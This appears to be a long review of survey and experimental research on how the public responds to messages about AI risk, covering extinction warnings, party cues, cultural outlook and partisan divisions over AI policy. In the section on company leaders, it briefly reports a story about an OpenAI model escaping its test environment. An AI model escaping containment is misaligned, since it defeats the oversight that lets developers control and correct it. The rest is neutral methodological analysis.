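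A clearer division appeared between social classes. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these. The advantage of safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller in the first group, and the advantage of governments over technology firms was 8.6 points larger. They had not planned this comparison, and they excluded people with only one or two of the three characteristics.

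## Experiments that test messages about AI risk

Lundgren and Tallberg recorded people's existing views of AI's risks. Other researchers have tried to change these views with headlines, news articles, written arguments and a public lecture, or have asked people to rank short messages against each other. Most of these studies report the effect on all participants together, and few break it down by group.

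### Headlines about catastrophe

Critics often argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this the distraction hypothesis and test it in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people from the online platform Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

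Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. The second read five about AI's present harms, the third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone and political slant the same across groups.

Respondents then rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. This wording mixes capability with likelihood, since someone can think AI capable of causing a disaster that will probably never happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the February experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the answers.

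| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms are likely | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
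| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms would have a large impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would, on average, pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and six of the seven estimates for present harms are positive. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in the May experiment, which narrowly misses the 5% significance threshold after adjustment and did not recur in the June experiment. The published p-values imply that the June results rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point ratings of present harms.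 But the June respondents were all American, so that experiment could have missed a real fall among British people, who made up half of the May sample.

Reading any five headlines about powerful AI might make people rate it as more capable of everything, including present harms. The comparison with people who read nothing can't rule this out, but comparing the catastrophe group with the group that read about benefits would help separate the effect of the warning from the effect of reading about AI at all.

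Respondents rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though extinction would be worse than any amount of misinformation. They may not have taken the existential outcomes literally, or the scale may not have gone high enough to capture the difference.

These results fit Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey, in which people more concerned about catastrophe also tended to be more concerned about present harms. However, someone can rate both dangers higher and still move extinction to the top of their priorities. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some respondents to rank the dangers, which tests priorities more directly, but the published article bases its conclusion on the ratings. The critics' argument is also partly about institutions, which could neglect a problem such as biased hiring software even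 if voters remained worried about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

### Longer articles, fear and hope

In 2025 the journal *Science Communication* published an experiment with longer messages. The researchers surveyed 3,165 US adults from an opt-in panel in May 2024. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group read nothing else. A second group also read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education, and a third read a parallel article on its harms in the same areas. All the answers were on scales from 1 to 7.

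| Answer | Benefits article | Harms article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on daily life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| The benefits of AI outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear effect | +0.21 |
| Trust in science to solve problems | No clear effect | −0.22 |
| Scientists should understand AI's problems before releasing more of it | No clear effect | +0.31 |

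(The second and third rows are identical in the published text, which may be a copying error.)

The harms article had at least about twice the effect of the benefits article on every question that both changed. These effects are much larger than those in a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, who used a single sentence warning that AI could "spell the end of humanity". Among people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no message.

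The length of the articles may explain some of the difference, as may the way the researchers handled inattentive people. They removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so it lost no one this way. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, and the article groups with 829 and 877. If the groups started out equal in size, more than a third of the people assigned to each article were missing from the analysis. Those who remained were probably more patient and more interested in AI than the control group, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were alike. The results are a better guide to the effect on people who read an article properly than to the effect on everyone who comes across it.

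The harms article also combined surveillance, errors, unfeeling robots and damage to education, so the experiment can't show which of these worried people, and it didn't test warnings about extinction.

The harms article changed people's beliefs about AI much more than their views on regulation, lowering expectations of AI's impact by 0.80 points but raising the rated importance of regulation by only 0.21. Some people may already have rated regulation near the top of the scale, and others may doubt that it would help.

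Johanna Roniger's MSc dissertation at the University of Oxford (summarised in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*) supports the second explanation. She showed 1,200 Americans warnings about existential risk from AI with different emotional appeals. A fearful appeal raised people's sense of the risk most, and fear was also important in winning support for a pause in AI development. A hopeful appeal did best at winning support for regulation, where convincing people that regulation would work seemed to matter even more than frightening them. The evidence about emotions is weaker than the evidence about the texts, because researchers can randomly assign what people read but not how they feel, and people who felt afraid may have been more inclined to support a pause anyway.

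### Ranking messages with MaxDiff

Campaigners usually have to choose among many possible messages. Trippenbach and colleagues compared 18 short messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using quotas and weights that included the 2024 presidential vote.

They used MaxDiff, a method that ranks messages by repeatedly asking for the most and least compelling of a small set. Each respondent saw 15 screens with four randomly chosen messages on each, and picked the message that would do most to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one that would do least. That makes 60 places for 18 messages, so each person saw each message about three times, and the whole sample saw it about 3,500 times. The simplest score is:

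score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

If people saw a message 3,500 times and chose it as the most compelling 1,200 times and the least compelling 675 times, it would score (1,200 − 675) / 3,500 = 0.15. A message that people always chose as the most compelling would score 1, and one that they chose equally often as the most and least compelling would score 0.

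MaxDiff asks people to choose from a small set of messages, which avoids two problems with asking them to rate each message from 1 to 5. Some people give every message a 4 or a 5, which makes the messages hard to tell apart, and some rate more harshly than others. Choosing from a small set is also easier than putting 18 messages in order.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by the three about children, which had the most consistent scores. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality. Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk as the worst theme across all demographics, but in their own breakdown it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to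 24.

A theme's score depends heavily on which messages represent it. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist that had made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the whole theme. The other two averaged about zero. Existential risk could likewise have scored badly because its three slogans happened to be weak. The themes also overlap, since an AI that helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction is one of the catastrophes that extinction campaigners warn about. The results may therefore apply more to vague warnings than to messages about catastrophe in general.

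Coming last does not mean that a message fails. On every screen one message gains a point and another loses one, so the scores must add up to zero when each message appears equally often, however good or bad the messages are. The same limitation applies to more sophisticated scoring, which usually assumes that each message has an underlying appeal, u, and that the chance of choosing message i as the most compelling is:

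P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

The sum covers the four messages on the screen. Adding 5 to the appeal of every message multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the probabilities don't change. The answers would therefore look the same whether people found all 18 messages inspiring or none of them.

The ranking also can't show that a message changes beliefs, because Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and did not measure opinions of AI after each message. Respondents were predicting what would move them to act, and such predictions are often wrong. In an experiment described in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), almost 43% of people said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% did. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups raise a similar doubt about their best theme,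 jobs. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

Nor can MaxDiff show whether a message widens a gap, because each party's scores add up to zero separately. Suppose three messages raise support for regulating AI by the following amounts, in percentage points, and that people always prefer the message that moves them more:

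| Message | Democrats | Republicans | Effect on a Democratic lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +9 | +4 | Widens it by 5 |
| Children | +7 | +3 | Widens it by 4 |
| Extinction | +1 | +2 | Narrows it by 1 |

Both parties would rank the messages in the same order, so a campaign group could truthfully report that the jobs message came first with both. But the jobs message would widen the gap between the parties the most, and the extinction message, ranked last, would be the only one to narrow it. The finding that Trump voters responded to messages about weapons is just as hard to interpret. It is a reason to test such messages on Republicans, but it doesn't show how much they would change Republicans' minds or how they would affect Democrats.

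Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor performance of messages about extinction partly to psychology. They argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers they can't relate to their own lives, but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect responses to messages about AI. Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the strongest version of the argument, that most people will dismiss such warnings, because their respondents became more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The two findings are compatible, because a person can believe a warning and not act on it. MaxDiff also tests each message on its own, so it can't show whether a warning of extinction works better after a discussion of jobs, which is the order Engagious used in its dial tests.

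### Asking the same people before and after

A cheaper way to test whether a message persuades people is to ask them the same question before and after they see it. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024), by the research group AI Impacts, describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again.

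In the first poll, the arguments seemed to backfire. Estimates fell for 21 people, rose for 7 and stayed the same for 12, although many of those who lowered their estimates said they had found the argument fairly compelling. A split this uneven would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. AI Impacts had printed counterarguments under each argument, and when it removed them in later polls, more people moved up than down. It concluded that the counterarguments had probably reversed the arguments' effect. But it did not randomly assign the counterarguments, so other differences between the polls could have contributed. If this explanation is right, an argument that works in an advertisement could have the opposite effect in a debate, where people also hear counterarguments.

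Even without counterarguments, the effect was small. In the largest poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same, and the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If the arguments had no effect and people were equally likely to move in either direction, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time.

One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its text was only that AI might contribute substantially to producing music. People rated it the third most compelling. It ranked third from last at raising estimates, but AI Impacts thought it looked much like the real arguments overall. This is a reason not to rely on people's ratings of how convincing a message is, and MaxDiff measures something close to those ratings.

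The ranking of the real arguments is too uncertain to be of much use. Dividing 500 people among eleven arguments leaves about 45 for each, so if 20% of them raised their estimates, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way. Arguments about familiar human processes getting out of hand seemed to do better than arguments about AI as a new kind of agent. The appeal to expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, did worst. It gave 5% as an example of the probability experts put on extinction, while the median participant started at 11%. A reader of the post suggested that people had moved towards the experts' number. If so, the argument would lower high estimates and raise low ones, bringing people closer together while appearing to fail as a warning. AI Impacts could check this by comparing people who started above 5% with people who started below it.

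The check would need a control group, because people's answers to the same question vary even when their beliefs don't. AI Impacts collected estimates with text boxes, sliders and buttons, and answers moved much more in both directions with sliders, probably because people couldn't find their original position again. Two people might both think the probability is about 20%, but one happens to answer 30% and the other 10%. When they answer again, each will on average answer close to 20%, so the gap seems to close even though nothing has persuaded either of them. Without a control group, an analyst who grouped people by their first answers would conclude that the argument had brought believers and doubters together.

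People also gave lower initial estimates when they answered with buttons, perhaps because two of the buttons, "less than 1%" and "1–5%", made low answers seem more acceptable. If a pollster offered buttons on the website and a text box on the phone app, a difference between older and younger people could come entirely from the devices they used.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that raises awareness of extinction risks, found larger changes with real news items. In *AI x-risk in the news*, the average estimate of the chance of human extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item. The largest rise followed an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development. Each item had its own survey, so differences between items may partly reflect differences between participants. Most participants could also have guessed which answer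 the researchers wanted.

### A public lecture at Harvard

The same problems affect a study of a much longer message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, of whom 89 completed both surveys and could be matched.

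The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. Agreement with the 2023 statement on extinction rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

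The effect depended on how much people said they had known about the subject before the event.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about it before.)

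Before the event, people's estimates were unrelated to their familiarity with the subject, but afterwards the more familiar people gave lower estimates. The event raised the average estimate and also opened a gap between newcomers and people who knew the subject. The evidence for this gap is weak among experts, only two of whom changed their answers. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people impressed by the talk may have decided that they had known little beforehand.

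People who had already heard a lot about the arguments did not start with higher estimates than newcomers, which is puzzling if the arguments have a lasting effect. The effect may fade, or people who read more about AI risk may also encounter more counterarguments. The newcomers may also have been unusual, since people who know little about AI risk but spend an evening hearing about it are probably already worried.

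The whole audience was unusual for the same reason. Before the talk, 93% of attendees agreed with the statement on extinction, compared with 59% of Americans in Rethink Priorities' research. Their median estimate was 50%, compared with 11% in the AI Impacts polls. The study therefore provides very little evidence of how the talk would affect an audience of doubters.

There was no control group either. Kestin and Soares calculate that a tendency to move upwards explains the changes in probability 3,734 times better than equal chances of moving up or down. This makes it very unlikely that people were changing their answers at random, but it doesn't show that the arguments persuaded them. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give the answer he hopes for, even anonymously. Some people who disliked the talk may also have left without taking the second survey. Forty people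 answered only the first survey, and if none of them changed their minds, the average rise would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk, and his institute campaigns on the issue. He and Kestin disclose both roles and discuss most of the study's weaknesses, but independent researchers would have had less at stake in the choice of questions and comparisons. Soares and Kestin could have dealt with several of the problems by inviting twice as many people as the hall could hold, choosing at random who attended, and surveying everyone on the same day.

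### Effects by party and by prior belief

None of these studies reports whether a message about extinction widens or narrows the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology but report only average effects. The *Science Communication* paper also reports only averages and leaves differences between groups to future research. Trippenbach and colleagues divide their results by vote and age, but they compare rankings. Kestin and Soares report changes by familiarity, not by party, and did not test whether the changes would have happened without the talk.

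The missing comparison matters because Republicans in Roniger's study already saw more risk from AI than Democrats did but were less supportive of regulating it. A message that frightened both parties equally would not change their disagreement over regulation, but one that persuaded Republicans that regulation works might narrow it.

There seems to be no randomised experiment published in 2026 that tests an extinction message and reports its effects by party or prior belief. In the closest experiment, Battiston and colleagues tested political statements about AI and jobs on 11,418 people and found that the statements mostly moved people who had previously held the opposite view. Field randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts, including a summary of the dangers by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention existential risk. This design is suitable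 for testing whether warnings affect worried experts and doubters differently, but with 111 experts, each text had only about 28 readers, or 14 worried experts and 14 doubters if they divided evenly. A registered trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, has a planned sample of 600 to 800 people, some of whom will be prompted to think about AI in terms of their economic or cultural identity. It addresses polarisation directly but does not test a warning about extinction.

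New experiments may also give different results from those of 2024 and 2025. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, September 2026) described how warnings from inside the AI industry had reached the general public, who increasingly heard them as a safety alarm. A control group today will include many people who have already heard the message, which would reduce the message's measured effect. If one party's supporters have heard more about it than the other's, that difference in exposure could also be mistaken for a difference in how the parties respond to the message.

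Researchers could learn something about party differences without a new survey, because Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, but they could detect only a large difference. In the June experiment, the headlines' effect would have to differ between two equally sized groups by about 0.6 points on the ten-point scale for existential harm to be distinguishable from chance. That is twice the headlines' average effect.

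## Messengers, party cues and political narratives

Most experiments on AI messages have tested the content of a message without attributing it to a politician or party. In politics, people usually know who is speaking, and that can divide them over a message that would otherwise affect everyone in much the same way. Issues tend to become partisan because people adopt the positions of leaders they trust, and because parties link new issues to their existing disputes.

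### Following party leaders

A party cue is information that a party or politician supports or opposes something. Its effect is hard to measure, because people choose parties they already agree with. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope avoided this problem in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2019. Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so they could truthfully tell some people that he backed a liberal policy and others that he backed a conservative one. Republicans moved towards the policies they were told Trump supported, whether those were liberal or conservative.

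The people who followed Trump most readily were strong Republicans, self-described conservatives, and those who approved of him or knew little about politics. Two explanations are plausible. Someone who knows little about a policy may reasonably assume that a politician they trust has thought about it, in which case more information should weaken the cue's effect. A committed partisan may just want to side with the party, in which case information would make little difference.

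Party cues can also reduce support for a policy. Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied what they told people about the parties' positions on a hypothetical free trade agreement. Support fell when people learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. Participants could not have known these positions beforehand, and most voters probably do not know the parties' positions on specific AI bills either.

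A party cue can open a wide gap between the parties while hardly changing average support nationally. Suppose 60% of each party supports mandatory safety tests for AI, and Trump then opposes them. If support falls by 10 points among Republicans and rises by 5 among Democrats, and the parties are equal in size, average support falls by only 2.5 points, but a 15-point gap opens between the parties.

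The effects of party cues may also accumulate over years. The preprint *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* reports that corrective information lowered people's estimates of vaccine harm only when it came from a source in their own party. This was equally true of Democrats and Republicans. The preprint therefore attributes the party gap mainly to the cumulative effect of what leaders have said, and less to a difference in how the parties' supporters handle evidence. If opinion on AI works the same way, an experiment with a single cue would understate the eventual party gap.

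### Cultural outlook and trusted experts

People can also divide over a new technology before any party has taken a position. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues studied this with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms. Polls had found that the few people who knew about nanotechnology mostly liked it, which suggested that others would come to like it as they learned more.

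Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested how information about nanotechnology affected the views of 1,862 Americans in December 2006. About 1,500 read a brief description of the technology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its potential benefits, such as new treatments for disease, and one on its potential risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. The added information divided people by their values without making them more favourable overall. People who cared more about equality and the community came to see more risk than people who cared more about individual freedom. The version in the journal *Nature Nanotechnology*, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), also reports no support for the idea that familiarity with the technology leads people to approve of it. People already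 inclined to like the technology had probably been more likely to read about it.

A follow-up in summer 2007 tested the effect of messengers. In its first stage, about 800 people read either the description alone or the description plus two arguments, one for suspending nanotechnology until researchers knew more about the risks and one for continuing. Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, measured how risky people thought it was on a six-point scale:

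| Group | Description only | With arguments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 3.66 | 3.57 | −0.10 |
| Communitarians | 3.63 | 3.76 | +0.12 |
| Everyone | 3.64 | 3.66 | +0.02 |

(The changes come from unrounded figures.)

The arguments had an average effect of almost zero and a gap effect of 0.22, which is small on a six-point scale. The gap effect also depends on which groups are compared. The gap between liberals and conservatives was 0.17 with or without the arguments, so a study that recorded only ideology would have found no polarising effect.

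In the second stage, another 800 or so people read the same arguments, now attributed to fictional university experts. Each expert had a photograph and a list of books that suggested their values, such as *The War on American Manhood* or *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. When an egalitarian expert argued for suspension and a traditionalist argued for continuing, the gap between egalitarian and traditionalist readers grew. When the experts swapped arguments, egalitarians became the more favourable group. When people were equally likely to see either kind of expert on either side, the gap nearly disappeared.

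Braman and colleagues acknowledge that such a complete swap is unlikely outside a laboratory. The mixed condition is more realistic and more useful for AI. It suggests that a warning about extinction is less likely to divide people if they hear both the warning and doubts about it from conservatives and liberals alike. But the experts were invented and had no party labels, and few participants had heard much about nanotechnology, whereas many Americans already have opinions about AI, Trump and the heads of AI companies.

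### How AI bills divided state legislators

Parties can deliberately tie AI to existing disputes. ITIF accuses the progressive left of relying on a story about inflation and job losses to win in the 2026 election, and sees Blue Rose's research on AI and affordability as part of that effort. Voters who hear about AI mainly as a cause of high prices are likely to judge it according to whom they already blame for those prices.

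Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, looked for the points where such disputes enter AI policy. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 US state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it. They combined the answers with case studies of AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022.

The legislators mostly agreed that AI was a problem. Given a choice of two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable. They disagreed more about what to do: 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferred formal government regulation. Anderson and Bishop found a similar pattern among the public, where the parties were equally worried about AI but far apart on whether they trusted the United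 States to regulate it. The partisan gap also varied by how AI was used. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say that the risks of police use outweighed the benefits (51% to 18%), but the parties hardly differed on personalised recommendations (53% to 48%).

The response rate was about 2%, so the legislators who replied may have been unusually interested in AI. Only about 43 were Democrats, so the survey can't reliably distinguish a party gap smaller than roughly 18 points from chance, and it can't establish that the parties agree. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports party differences over several specific measures in surveys of local officials from 2022 and 2023. Republicans were less supportive of auditing hiring software for bias and of regulation to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair". The second item combines safety with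 fairness, so it doesn't show whether the parties would differ over safety alone.

Jacobson and colleagues propose four possible triggers of partisanship. The table gives an example of each from their case studies.

| Possible trigger | More agreement | More division |
|---|---|---|
| How people define the problem | Idaho, 2019: nobody can see how software scores defendants before trial | Colorado, 2021: insurers' algorithms may discriminate by race |
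| The policy tool | Illinois, 2019: employers must tell applicants that AI will review their video interviews, and get their consent | Illinois, 2021: some employers that use AI in hiring must report applicants' race to the state |
| Who takes part | Colorado, 2022: six academics support limits on facial recognition, while police and other users disagree among themselves | Colorado, 2021: insurers oppose civil-rights and consumer groups |
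| The policy area | Colorado, 2022: a facial recognition bill covers schools as well as police | Colorado, 2021: a bill falls within an old dispute over regulating insurance |

The Idaho bill shows how politicians can avoid a trigger. It originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents denied that racial bias was a problem, so the Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and kept the one for public access to the software's workings. The legislature then passed the bill unanimously. A trade group for the bail industry, which loses business when courts release defendants without bail, had helped draft the bill. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of manoeuvre "subsystem shopping", which means placing a new issue in whichever policy area offers the best chance of agreement.

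They also warn of "pseudo-consensus", in which both parties vote for a weak rule for opposite reasons. Democrats may see the rule as a first step towards stronger regulation, and Republicans as a way to avoid further regulation. In Illinois, the 2019 agreement began to break down in 2021, when some Republicans voted against the reporting requirement.

The cases can't show which trigger mattered most. Colorado's two bills differed in technology, witnesses and policy area, so any of these could explain why one passed on a party-line vote and the other won some Republican support. The study also covers only bills that became law, so it misses any that failed because of partisanship. None of the four cases concerned catastrophic risk. Extinction is a new problem that neither party owns, which should favour agreement. But the proposed measures against it, such as licensing AI companies or halting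 development, involve strict government control, which Republican legislators tended to resist.

### Company leaders and a real incident

Engagious ran its two rounds of dial tests separately with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The warnings in the July script came from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Most participants in August had not heard of the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and Engagious reports that the story made catastrophic risk plausible to both conservatives and liberals.

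One explanation is that conservatives distrust company leaders. Another is that they wanted evidence of something that had already happened, and would have been equally unmoved by a prediction from a conservative. The tests were not randomised, and they can't separate these explanations because the August script both removed the speakers and added an event. The number of participants isn't published, but focus groups usually have about ten people, so two or three unusual participants could account for a difference between conservatives and liberals.

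The findings about policy depend less on comparing the two rounds. In July, participants supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In both rounds, conservatives were more receptive to specific rules than to "more regulation", which fits the importance of policy tools in the state legislatures. Some liberals accepted the rules but doubted that the government would enforce them competently. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if America did, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. Campaigners might therefore lose less conservative support by proposing a mandatory off switch than by calling for regulation in general. A randomised experiment could test this.

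### Speeches about AI and jobs

Battiston and colleagues did use random assignment, in an experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. It ran from 10 October to 4 November 2024, and the samples matched each country's population on age, gender and region. A control group of 3,304 read no statement. The others read one of three short speeches by a fictional politician, who had no party:

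- The optimistic speech said that automation and AI would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised to promote them.
- The pessimistic speech said that they would destroy jobs, lower wages and enrich "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced speech said that either could happen, and promised to do both.

Participants had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue. They then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three petitions that matched the speeches. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

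| Answer | Control group | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | 64% | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Would sign any petition | 45% | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear effect |
| Would sign the optimistic petition | 12% | No clear effect | −3.4 | No clear effect |
| Would sign the pessimistic petition | 17% | −2.3 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

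The speeches shifted people's preferences in the expected direction, but none made people more willing to sign a petition, and two made them less willing. The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention the most. It also raised by 12.1 percentage points the share of people who mentioned job losses as a reason. Of the roughly 320 people who signed a petition on Change.org, 52% chose the balanced one.

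Before showing people the speeches, Battiston and colleagues asked them to describe in their own words how automation and AI were affecting jobs. An AI model classified 37% of the answers as pessimistic, 23% as balanced and 11% as optimistic, and most of the rest as "don't know". The optimistic speech lowered demand for intervention only among the pessimists. The other two speeches led more people to mention job losses, and most of that increase came from the optimists. People changed their answers most when a speech contradicted their earlier beliefs, which brought optimists and pessimists closer together.

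This is better evidence of convergence than a before-and-after poll. Optimists who read a speech were compared with optimists who did not, so random variation in people's answers can't explain the result, but the answer format might. Suppose 80% of pessimists and 40% of optimists want politicians to intervene, and a speech persuades a quarter of those who don't. Support rises by 5 points among pessimists and 15 among optimists, although the speech was equally persuasive to both. The gap narrows only because more optimists were left to persuade.

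Battiston and colleagues also conclude that the speeches reduced polarisation, based on an index of which petitions people chose:

polarisation = 4 × share choosing the optimistic petition × share choosing the pessimistic petition

The index is 1 if half choose the optimistic petition and half the pessimistic one, and 0 if nobody chooses one of the two. The shares appear to leave out people who would not sign anything, which is a serious weakness. In the control group, 12% would sign the optimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 17% the pessimistic one, so the index is 4 × (12/45) × (17/45) = 0.40. If a quarter of the optimistic signers decided to sign nothing, it would fall to 4 × (9/42) × (17/42) = 0.35 without anyone changing their mind about AI. Something like this seems to have happened with the balanced speech, which had the largest effect on the index. It lowered support for the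 optimistic petition by 3.4 percentage points and raised the share who would sign nothing by 3.5.

The speeches' effects also differed between groups, though not significantly between left, right and centre. Among people over 65, the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points, and the speeches made this group more polarised as measured by the index. The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 2.7 in Germany, a difference of about 8 points with a margin of error of about 6. Battiston and colleagues nevertheless describe the three countries' results as similar.

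None of the effects on policy views remained when 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey about two months later. A single speech is soon forgotten, so a campaign would have to repeat it, and opponents would have replied by then.

### From jobs to extinction

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue: Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential* tested political arguments without party cues. The politician in the experiment had no party and no opponent. In Barber and Pope's study, party cues moved Republicans in both directions. The paper's subtitle could suggest that campaigners have little to fear from party politics, but the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if Democrats adopted one of the speeches and Republicans adopted another.

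The speeches were also entirely about work. Almost everyone has some idea of what losing a job would mean, but many people have never considered how AI could cause extinction. Some doubters think extinction from AI is impossible and might dismiss a speech about it, whereas someone optimistic about jobs might listen to a speech about job losses. However, Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties have avoided AI because nobody knows who will gain or lose from it. Nobody would gain from extinction, so parties may have even less reason to take opposite sides on it. The cost of preventing it would still fall unevenly, and parties could easily divide over that.

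Opinion has also changed since 2024. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that until the end of 2025 there was no significant party difference in how likely Americans thought they were to lose work to AI. By early 2026 there was a gap of 4.2 points. The convergence in the 2024 experiment may depend on people not yet knowing what their party thinks.

Balanced information drove people apart in the nanotechnology studies, which is another reason for caution. Participants in those studies read separate arguments for and against and could accept whichever suited their values, while the balanced speech on AI combined both sides into a single recommendation. The nanotechnology studies also grouped people by their values, whereas the AI study grouped them by their beliefs about the technology. An experiment on extinction risk could settle whether these differences matter by measuring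 both values and beliefs about AI, and randomly assigning people to read either two opposing arguments or one balanced one.

### Party cues on AI itself

No published experiment seems to have tested how people's views on extinction risk from AI change when they are told where a real party or politician stands on it.

The Institute for Family Studies surveyed nearly 6,200 Americans in a national sample and six states. It asked whether they would be more or less likely to vote for a candidate in their district, and randomly varied the candidate's party and position on AI. Voters on both sides were more likely to support candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates lost support, even among Republicans, if they wanted to stop states from regulating AI. In the states where he did worst, Republicans favoured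 such candidates.

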